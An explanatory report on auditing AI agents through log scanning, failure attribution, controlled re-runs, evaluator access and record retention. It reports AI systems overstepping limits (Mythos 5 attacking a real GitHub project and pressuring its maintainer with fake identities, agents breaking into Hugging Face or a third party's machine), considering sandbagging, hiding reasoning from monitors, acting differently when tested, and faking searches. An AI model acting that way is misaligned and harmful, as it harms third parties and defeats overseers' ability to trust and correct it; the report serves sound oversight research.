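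The refusal scanner did much better. Dubois and colleagues report 99.0% accuracy across the four categories and an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent refused at all. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so neither can have been below about 99.6%. However, the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner and then credits the scores to Claude Sonnet 4. This matters because the paper advises validating a scanner again whenever the model changes. After reviewing the results, the researchers also widened one category to include agents that gave up and called the task unsolvable, then ran the scanner on the same validation set. A fresh set would have tested the new wording more fairly, and Kirgis and colleagues recommend using one where possible.

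Even an excellent scanner produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of an airline's 100,000 conversations end in an improper refund, and that a scanner catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 conversations with improper refunds and 999 other conversations, for a precision of about 9%. On a validation sample in which half the conversations ended in an improper refund, the same scanner would have a precision of about 99%. If the airline used the share of conversations flagged as its error rate, it would report 1.1% instead of the true 0.1%.

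Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. If staff only want to find improper refunds, they can read 1,094 conversations instead of 100,000, and their main worry should be the five the scanner missed. If they want to know how often something happens, or whether it makes failure more likely, they need to account for both kinds of error.

### Tracing a failure to its source

Finding where a long run went wrong is harder than scanning for a refusal. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Given the log of a failed run, a language model must identify the responsible agent and the step with the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the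 earliest counts.

The best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. The task is hard for people too. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels and were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of them.

Researchers have since built larger collections and better methods. *FALAT* (2026) follows dependencies between steps to separate the source of an error from its later effects. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which supplies complete traces and a system that investigators can run again. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected much longer runs, averaging 156 steps. In November, *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model that learns from labelled failures which words tend to mark the faulty step.

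| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184, natural | Best original method | 14.2% |
| Who&When, automatically designed systems | Natural | FALAT | 46.0% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | Natural | FALAT | 29.1% |
| TraceElephant | 220, natural | Reading the full trace | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | 220, natural | Reading and re-running | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140, natural | Its authors' own method | 24.1% |
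| CatchBench | 126, natural | RecordRoute | 37.5% |
| Who&When Pro | 6,257, injected | RecordRoute | 88.5% |

In a natural failure, the agent makes the mistake on its own. In an injected failure, researchers cause an error at a step they choose. This lets them label the faulty step with certainty and little effort, but it can leave traces that ordinary mistakes don't. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found such a trace in Who&When Pro, where the logs of one game-playing agent contained no reasoning text after the injected error. In those runs, a rule that picked the last step with reasoning text identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time without using the content of that text.

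Language models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, about 41 percentage points above GPT-4.1. When they filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while models without such training lost at most nine. The trained models had largely learned to detect where the text stopped. RecordRoute's 88.5% covers many other systems, so this flaw can't fully explain that score. But RecordRoute's much lower scores on natural failures suggest that injected errors are easier to spot.

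*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing each method with rules that always guess the first, middle or last step. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on agent frameworks absent from its training data, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs overall, while always guessing the last step was right in 49.4%.

Long runs are difficult for a different reason. An early mistake in a plan may have no visible effect until much later. With the same language model, five existing methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of Who&When failures but only 3% to 13% of those in LongRCA Bench, where runs are longer. The tasks also differ, so length may not fully explain the gap. *TrajAudit* (2026), which examined coding agents, found that its method located 19% to 26% of the errors made in the first fifth of a run, compared with 54% to 57%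 of those made around the middle. For early mistakes, the method often picked the step where the effect appeared. More capable models help a little. On a sample of 200 runs from LongRCA Bench, the best method found 27.0% of the steps with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3, and newer models may do better.

The scores also depend on what the log contains. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the traces, step accuracy fell from 30% to 17% and agent accuracy from 66% to 54%. This supports recording inputs as well as outputs. However, the reader in these tests also had the correct answer to the agent's task. Without it, step accuracy on full traces was 26.1%, which is probably closer to what an airline could expect when nobody yet knows what the agent should have done.

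Many failures have no obvious single origin, so 100% is not a natural target. When two people independently labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and more than a third of the pairs of labels were over 20 steps apart. Experts later reviewed the disagreements, which improved the final labels.

Which error counts as the cause of a failure can also depend on the definition used. Suppose the refund agent misreads a customer's insurance status, and a second agent that checks refunds approves the payment anyway. LongRCA Bench would generally attribute the failure to the misreading, because it was the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. TraceElephant would attribute it to the checker, because the failure was still avoidable until the check. An airline that wants to assign responsibility has to choose between these definitions, however accurate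 its scanner is.

### Better benchmarks, or better reading

Kirgis and colleagues consider three objections to making log analysis a standard part of evaluation. One is that better benchmarks would remove the need for it, because scores could be trusted if the answer keys were right and the loopholes closed. They reply that designers cannot foresee every shortcut, particularly as tasks become longer and agents more capable.

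The reply is convincing about shortcuts but less so about the paper's own case study. Most of the τ-bench faults were ordinary mistakes that a careful reviewer could have caught by checking the tasks against the policy and the database before any agent ran. In practice nobody caught them all, and the logs showed where to look. Reading logs is therefore partly a way to improve benchmarks. Evaluators would duplicate less work if they shared their findings, since the Amazon team and Kirgis and colleagues found many of the same faults without knowing of each other's work. The paper proposes a public register of known problems for each benchmark and the routine release of logs, with gated access where needed.

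Another objection is that outcomes are what matter in the real world, so an agent that succeeds by an unexpected route has still succeeded, and separate tests can measure damaging or dangerous actions. The reply is that evaluations are meant to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, so it matters whether the same approach would work in a different setting.

This is clearly right about the Cybench agents, because a company's real systems don't come with published solutions. It is less clear when the shortcut would also be available at work, because a programmer who finds an existing fix online and adapts it has usually done the job well. The objection is also right that evaluators could score more outcomes than they do now. An improper refund is an outcome, and once evaluators know that customers will push for one, a benchmark can count how often agents give in. The reply is strongest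 for conduct that doesn't affect the result. OpenAI's model o3 once considered deliberately underperforming on a test before answering honestly, and its final answer would have looked the same without that reasoning. An evaluator would want to know about it, even allowing for the limits of reasoning text.

The most serious objection is that if a language model is too unreliable to trust as an agent, an evaluator has little reason to trust one as a scanner of other agents' logs. Checking the scanner with another model would raise the same doubt about that model. Kirgis and colleagues answer that looking for a specific behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, and that an imperfect signal is still useful.

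The evidence supports this reply for narrow questions. A scanner identified refusals almost perfectly on the validation set, and people can check its labels, which stops the regress as long as they agree with one another. The evidence is much weaker for broad questions. Judgements that a task was faulty were correct 66% to 73% of the time, and attempts to find the step where a natural failure began usually pick the wrong one. Log readers can also take shortcuts themselves. The models that Xu and Gao trained to read logs earned near-perfect scores that way, much as the Cybench agents did. An airline could reasonably let a validated scanner count the refunds that lacked insurance, but it should have a person check the scanner's explanation of why they happened.

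Reading logs also costs money that an evaluator with a fixed budget could spend on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a small set of logs closely yields more information than additional runs, but they don't measure this. They are surely right about the faulty τ-bench tasks, where more runs would only have given a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. More runs may well be the better use of the money when evaluators have already checked a test and have only two or three runs of each task.

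## The case for testing the running system rather than relying on its records

Reading a log closely can suggest why an agent acted as it did, but the log records only what happened in one case. Suppose an economy passenger without insurance threatens to post a bad review, and the refund agent pays. The transcript shows that the threat came before the payment, but not whether the agent would have paid anyway, perhaps because it had misread the fare class. To find out, an investigator has to rerun the conversation repeatedly, with and without the threat. If the agent pays just as often without it, the threat made no difference.

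Comparing many past conversations is a weaker test than re-running one without the threat. Customers who threaten bad reviews may tend to have more expensive tickets or messier bookings, and either could explain why the agent pays them more often. A re-run keeps the ticket and the booking the same and changes only the threat. Auditors can also use re-runs to answer questions that the log's designers didn't anticipate.

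METR applied similar reasoning to serious incidents in a note of 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which independent researchers would lead the investigation or review it in depth. They would establish which models misbehaved, under what conditions and with what safeguards, and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. Investigators cannot answer that last question from logs, because it concerns something that never happened. They would therefore need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

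METR also wants investigators to trace the behaviour to its origin in training. They could search the training data for similar episodes. A stronger test would be an ablation, in which they remove part of the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. This is the same idea as deleting the threat from the refund conversation, but it requires far more resources, and METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

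In a case from the same month, re-runs showed how often a model would repeat an attack. During a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It also created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the attack failed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic later restarted the exercise many times from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%.

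The original transcript could not have supplied any of these figures. They show that the attack did not happen by chance, and that the situation alone did not produce it. The comparison is slightly unfair to Mythos 5 because the other models had to continue from steps they might not have taken themselves, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points or more.

### What a re-run needs

To re-run a conversation with the refund agent, an investigator has to rebuild the situation piece by piece:

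1. **Model.** The investigator needs the exact version, because providers sometimes change the model behind a product name. The surest way to keep it is to keep the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.
2. **Sampling settings.** These include the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, and the seed that started the random number generator.
3. **Scaffold.** The same code has to assemble the prompts, read the tool calls, handle errors and shorten long conversations.
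4. **Prompts.** The model needs the standing prompt, the tool definitions and the customer's messages, word for word and in the same order.
5. **Retrieved documents.** If the airline has since corrected its refund policy, the agent has to see the uncorrected text.
6. **Tool responses.** The booking tool has to return what it returned on the day, including any errors.
7. **State of the environment.** The bookings, payments and clock have to match, since a rule about the first 24 hours after purchase depends on the time.

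A full transcript supplies most of the prompts, documents and tool responses, but only for the path that the agent took. If the agent checks the customer's insurance in the re-run, which it never did originally, the transcript has no response to that request. The investigator then needs either a copy of the booking database from that day or a simulated tool that makes up a plausible answer, in which case the result depends partly on the simulation. Either way, the re-run must have no connection to real payments.

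*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* also recommends including the temperature and seeds in the incident report, since they are rarely sensitive. Scaffold code and the model are more sensitive, so the paper suggests that developers let investigators use them on site or through a specially built interface. An airline that rents its model can preserve everything on the list except the model itself, for which it depends on the provider. If the provider retires the model, as OpenAI did with one after the July incident, a re-run is possible only if the provider has kept a copy and agrees to run it.

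An investigator who lacks some of these pieces can still test the current system. The test would show whether customers face the problem today, which may matter more to the airline, but it would be weak evidence about why the agent paid last March.

### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even a perfect reconstruction may not reproduce the original answer. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token and normally picks one partly at random. Even when the temperature is set to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, most servers don't always return the same output for the same input.

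The reason is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A model performs billions of such operations, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens it picks. Everything after that token may then change too.

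Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab worked out in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) why the order changes between runs. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the server divides up the arithmetic. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The researchers asked one open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

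When the researchers rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected their order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the best version of the fix took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open models, have since added modes that apply this kind of fix. An airline that runs its own model can therefore choose exact repeatability if it accepts slower responses, while one that rents a model can only ask its provider for repeatability.

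Exact repeatability is useful for checking a record. If a replay under identical conditions gives a different answer from the one in the log, either the log or the reconstruction is wrong. But exact replays don't show how the agent usually behaves, since a hundred of them contain no more information than one. To learn that, the investigator should leave the randomness in and use the same settings customers get.

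### How repeated runs become a measurement

If an investigator runs a situation *n* times and the agent pays a wrong refund in *x* of those runs, the estimated rate of wrong refunds is *x*/*n*. Even if *x* is zero, the true rate may be above zero.

Let *p* be the true chance of a wrong refund in each run. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no wrong refunds in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound, which is the highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

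For 100 runs without a wrong refund, the bound is 3/100, or 3% (the exact formula gives 2.95%). If the airline handles 10,000 such requests a year, the test can't rule out as many as 300 wrong refunds a year. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the airline would need about 3,000 runs without a wrong refund. That many runs would take little time for short chats, but might be impractical for an agent that works for hours on each task.

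The bound also applies only to the kinds of conversations the investigator sampled. Running one conversation 100 times measures how the agent treats that customer, but may reveal little about how it treats a customer who words the request differently. Running 100 different conversations once each is usually a better way to estimate the rate across customers.

The measured rate of harmful actions depends on which models are pooled and where the runs start. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs (8.2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.5% to 14%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, so the pooled figure probably understates its rate and overstates that of most other models. The 83% in Anthropic's replays is how often Mythos 5 attacked after reaching a particular point. Restarting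 a run just before the harmful step tends to produce a high rate, so investigators should report the starting point with the rate.

To test a cause, the investigator compares two rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the refund agent pays in 60 of 100 re-runs with the threat of a bad review and in five of 100 without it. The difference is 55 percentage points, give or take about ten. At most five of every 60 payments made under the threat would have happened without it, so the threat was necessary for at least 55 in 60, or 92%. This is about as much as re-runs can show about the cause of one particular payment.

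A single run of each version would be poor evidence. Even if the threat had no effect and the agent paid 60% of the time either way, one pair of runs would show a payment with the threat and a refusal without it 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4).

### Whether reasoning text explains a decision

Re-runs are important partly because an agent's written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced its answer. This can happen even when a passage looks like an explanation, such as "the customer has no insurance, but I'll make an exception."

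In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning text mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most cases, but the researchers could detect it because they had run each question both ways.

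These results may be too pessimistic about longer tasks. A model can follow a hint without writing anything about it, but it can't easily plan a complicated attack that way. Scott Emmons and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had much more trouble hiding their intentions when they had to work through the task in writing. Reasoning text should therefore be more reliable for a long hacking exercise than for a yes-or-no decision on a refund. Training can make it less reliable, though. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the cheating.

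Asking the model afterwards is no better, because it writes a new explanation instead of retrieving an old one. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's machine during a misconfigured hacking exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that only 1% of the passages in its reasoning considered whether the machine might belong to an unrelated party. When Anthropic later questioned the model repeatedly, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise. The other 21% accepted that the machine was real but still treated attacking it as allowed within the test. The answers fit the recorded reasoning fairly well, but an investigator who had asked only once would have got only one of these two accounts.

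The Mythos 5 case better illustrates what an altered re-run adds, because the re-runs suggest that clearer labels on real targets would not have been enough to stop the model's attacks. The model's reasoning often treated real targets as simulated, so someone with only the first transcript could reasonably have concluded that it attacked by mistake and recommended better labels. AISI tested this explanation by repeatedly giving the model information that its targets were real people with no connection to the exercise. Kumari reports that the model continued to attempt attacks, and that when asked whether going ahead would cause harm, it often acknowledged the risk and then went ahead.

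Altered re-runs also have limits, because they test only the factors that an investigator thinks to change, and reasoning text is often the best source of ideas about what to change. On TraceElephant, re-running the failed systems made the faulty step only slightly easier to find. Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes that work only in combination. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together, in which case testing them separately would not have revealed the cause.

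### Tests built from past conversations

Developers can use the same method before anything goes wrong, by running a new model on old conversations. OpenAI described one version in *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (2025). The researchers take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, delete the old model's last answer and have the new model write a replacement. A language model then checks the replacements for unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving the user.

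The method helped OpenAI discover that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then behaved as if it had run a search. OpenAI traced this behaviour to a training fault that had rewarded superficial use of the browser. The behaviour later accounted for most of the deception that OpenAI found in GPT-5.1 after release. So in at least one case, past conversations brought out a new model's most common form of deception, even though nobody had written a test for it. This is encouraging, but one success is only weak evidence of how accurately such tests predict the rate of a behaviour, especially a rare one.

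Old conversations also make convincing tests, because real people wrote them. Models often recognise artificial ones. LiFO's *«Νομίζω ότι με δοκιμάζετε»*, a Greek news report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports Anthropic's finding that the model showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of automated scenarios. Models tend to follow rules more strictly when they recognise a test, so the results make them look better than they are. If an agent grants wrong refunds to 10% of customers but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 13% of tests at random, the measured rate would be 8.7%, a small error. The error would be much larger if the agent mainly recognised tests with insistent customers, because those are the cases in which it would otherwise grant a wrong refund. OpenAI found that models recognised its replayed conversations as tests less often than they recognised purpose-built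 ones.

An airline could do the same before changing the model behind its refund agent. It could take 3,000 past conversations that ended in a refund decision, have the new model make each decision again, and compare its decisions with the policy. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate a new system's results from old logs alone, but running the new model is more direct when the airline can do so.

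The replay is most reliable for a single decision. If the new model asks a question that the old one didn't, the log has no customer reply to it, and the airline must simulate one. Replacing one answer can't reveal faults that develop over hundreds of steps, such as those in the hacking exercises. The tests also rely on stored conversations, so an operator that wants to test its running system well has a reason to keep more records.

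### What outside evaluators can use

Whether an outsider can do any of this depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished several levels:

- **Black-box access** lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability of each next token.
- **White-box access** covers the weights and internal activity, so the auditor can also retrain the model to bring out hidden behaviour.
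- **Outside-the-box access** covers material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

Black-box access is enough to measure how often the refund agent pays after a threat, but an ablation needs the training data and the means to train. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it lets an auditor put new questions to the specific system under review. It also claims that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. For agents, this is true only if the auditor tests the same version with the same scaffold and tools, and the model doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

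Until recently, outside evaluators of the leading models had limited access and worked under the developer's control. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the raw reasoning text and access through an interface to the model, including a version without some of its usual restrictions. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot with several companies, any of which could withdraw partway through or remove non-public information. METR explicitly noted these removals only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

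Anthropic changed its terms in October 2026 with *An update on independent evaluators*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators get less, and those in the lowest of three tiers still need approval to publish. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists Anthropic's four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

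Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report suggest that access makes a difference. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under the older terms, had only the internal report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The comparison is loose because the sections cover different subjects, but the second review shows that an evaluator with extensive access can still publish a disagreement.

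OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quote the terms at length:

| Assessor | Task | Access and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months |
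| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved copies of the model from that run, with its transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, tests and results, for six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Internal models and systems; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

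METR's access to copies of a model saved at different stages of training is especially useful for finding the causes of a behaviour. METR can test each copy in the same situation and see when the behaviour appeared.

Critics point out that this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to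 deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate.

These limits matter less for re-runs than for other parts of an investigation, because an assessor with the right model and environment can measure a rate without interviewing anyone. But employees often know which situation is worth re-running, and an assessor who can't talk to them freely may choose the wrong one. Apollo's terms also prevent it from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

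Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so its staff presumably can't build tests from customers' conversations themselves. The new arrangements cover only the companies that develop models, not the businesses that deploy them. An outside auditor of the refund agent would need the model from its provider and the scaffold, prompts and booking data from the airline, so neither company could supply a complete re-run alone.

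## The case for keeping fewer records, and what the law requires

Passengers who ask for a refund usually explain why, so the refund agent's transcripts mention illnesses, deaths and lost jobs alongside names and travel dates. Some of these details concern relatives who never contacted the airline. The airline benefits from storing the transcripts, but the people mentioned in them bear much of the risk if they leak. Each transcript can harm somebody for as long as it is stored, even though most will never matter to an audit.

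Agents tend to gather more personal data than older software because their logs include whatever their tools return. If the booking tool returns a passenger's whole profile when the agent needs only the fare class, the log will contain the whole profile. An agent that reads email or writes code can log contracts, source code and passwords. The logs also contain the airline's own secrets. A customer who learned from a leaked prompt that the payment system checks only refunds above $500 could avoid the check by asking for two smaller refunds.

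Logs sometimes leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys.

The damage from a breach grows with the retention period. An airline that handles 1,000 conversations a day stores 30,000 of them if it deletes each one after 30 days, and 730,000 if it keeps them for two years. The usefulness of the records probably grows much more slowly, because most passengers who dispute a refund do so fairly soon. If, for illustration, 80% of complaints arrive within 30 days, moving to a two-year limit would expose about 24 times as many conversations to help with at most a quarter more complaints.

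Some harms take longer to notice, though. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes an agent that finds, interviews and hires staff for a company over a long period. Any bias might become clear only when somebody looks at many companies' decisions together, and under a 30-day limit on keeping records, most of the evidence would be gone by then. The paper presents activity logs as one way to detect such problems, but it also warns about privacy and the concentration of power, and it does not recommend that companies adopt activity logs immediately.

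The cost of storage is a weaker argument for keeping fewer records. If a short chat takes up 50 kilobytes, a year of the airline's conversations would take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Long runs can need far more. Suppose an agent calls its model 1,000 times, and each call adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation that the scaffold resends in full. Storing the complete input to every call would take about 500 million tokens, or 2 gigabytes, but nearly all of that is repetition. Engineers can avoid it by storing each new piece once, which takes a million tokens, or about 4 megabytes.

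Human review is the larger expense. Reviewing 1% of the year's conversations, at five minutes each, would take staff about 300 hours. That is a reason to review fewer transcripts, but it doesn't by itself justify deleting the rest.

Operators may also want fewer records for less admirable reasons, since nobody can use a deleted log against them. One sign of good faith is that they set a deletion schedule in advance and follow it whether or not the records would help them.

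### Providers' defaults and zero retention

When an airline rents its model, the model's provider often keeps a copy of conversations too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. OpenAI's documentation that year also gave 30 days as the usual limit for keeping logs used to detect abuse of its API.

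Default retention periods differ between products and can change quickly. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a five-year retention period for consumers who let it train on their chats. An airline that needs a particular period should therefore put it in the contract.

Both companies also offered zero-retention agreements to approved customers. Under such an agreement, the provider stores neither the request nor the answer after responding, unless the law requires it to. The agreement covers only the provider's copy, so the airline can still keep its own full transcript.

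Even then, investigators lose the provider's copy, which could have confirmed that the airline hadn't edited its own. Some providers also show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the full text may not be kept anywhere.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* accepts that zero retention may rule out a thorough investigation, and suggests that strict eligibility rules could reduce certain incidents, such as misuse. That seems right for misuse, because a provider can turn away customers it doesn't trust. Eligibility rules would do much less to prevent accidents, since an honest airline can still deploy an agent that misreads its refund policy.

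### One transcript kept four ways

Operators have options between keeping a full transcript and deleting it. Suppose a passenger with an economy ticket and travel insurance tells an airline's refund agent that she has to cancel because her father has had a stroke. The agent looks up the booking, finds the insurance, gets her explicit consent, cancels the ticket and refunds $420. The airline could keep the full text, a redacted text with labels in place of personal details, a short summary, or only a hash of the text.

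| Later question | Full text | Redacted text | Summary | Hash only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the agent refund? | Yes | Yes | If the summary includes it | No |
| Did the insurance cover her reason? | Yes | If the label keeps the type of reason | If the summary is accurate | No |
| Did she agree before the agent cancelled? | Yes | Yes | If the summary is accurate | No |
| Would the agent have paid without the mention of a stroke? | Yes, by re-running it | Roughly, with invented details | No | No |
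| Is the copy that she produces genuine? | Yes, if the airline's copy is trustworthy | In part | No | Yes, if the copy is identical |
| Did the agent treat people with poor English differently? | Yes, with many transcripts | Often | Rarely | No |

Redaction keeps most of the value, but a careless redactor can remove the one detail that the refund rule depends on. An auditor can't tell from the label "health information" whether the insurance covered the reason, but probably can from "serious illness of a parent", which still reveals less than the original sentence. The airline therefore has to consult the policy when it chooses its labels, just as it does when it chooses its log fields. Redaction also doesn't guarantee anonymity, because a rare route and an exact travel date may be enough to identify a passenger.

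A summary is smaller and easier to read than a full transcript, but once the transcript is deleted, nobody can discover the summary's mistakes. If the agent misread "my father's business partner" as "my father" and then wrote the summary, the summary would repeat the error and make the refund look proper. Summaries are reasonably safe for counting how many refunds involved illness, provided somebody has first checked a sample against full transcripts, but they are poor evidence in a dispute over a single refund.

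The hash is the most private option, but it allows the fewest questions to be answered. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma produces a completely different result. If the passenger has saved the exact text, the airline can confirm that it is the original by hashing her copy and comparing the two hashes, but it can't recover the text from the hash if she has lost it.

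An exact match is hard to get because the passenger saw only the chat, while the airline's transcript also contains tool calls and reasoning text. The airline would therefore need to hash each message separately. This would also let it later replace a sensitive message with its hash while an auditor could still verify the others.

Hashing also protects short entries poorly. A refund between one cent and $1,000 has only 100,000 possible values, and an ordinary laptop can hash them all in well under a second to find the one that matches. To prevent this, engineers add a long random value to each entry before hashing it and keep that value secret. A format that stores tool arguments only as hashes needs this precaution to hide values as predictable as a price.

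The airline might reasonably keep the full text for a month or two, then keep a redacted text with the policy fields and hashes of the original messages for longer. The right periods depend on how late complaints arrive, which the airline can learn from its own complaint records.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main record-keeping duties to "high-risk" systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A bank's loan-scoring model would generally fall under these rules, but an airline's refund agent probably would not. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it.

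| Article | Duty | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Provider |
| 26 | Monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and pass on risks and incidents | Deployer |
| 72 | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's life | Provider |
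| 73 | Report serious incidents and investigate them | Provider, or the deployer if it cannot reach the provider |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system once it is on the market, and monitor its use by deployers. It specifies fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result.

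For every other high-risk use, the provider has to work out which fields these purposes require. A bank's log might satisfy the article and still lack a fact that a rejected applicant's case depends on. Even the biometric list covers only inputs that led to a match, so an auditor could use such a log to study false matches, but not to find out how often the system missed somebody it should have recognised.

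Six months is the minimum, and a longer period applies if the system's purpose calls for it. But both Article 19, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* make an exception where other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

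If a deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must also tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Article 72 requires the provider to gather evidence from deployers and other sources, which is close to a legal duty to evaluate a system after release.

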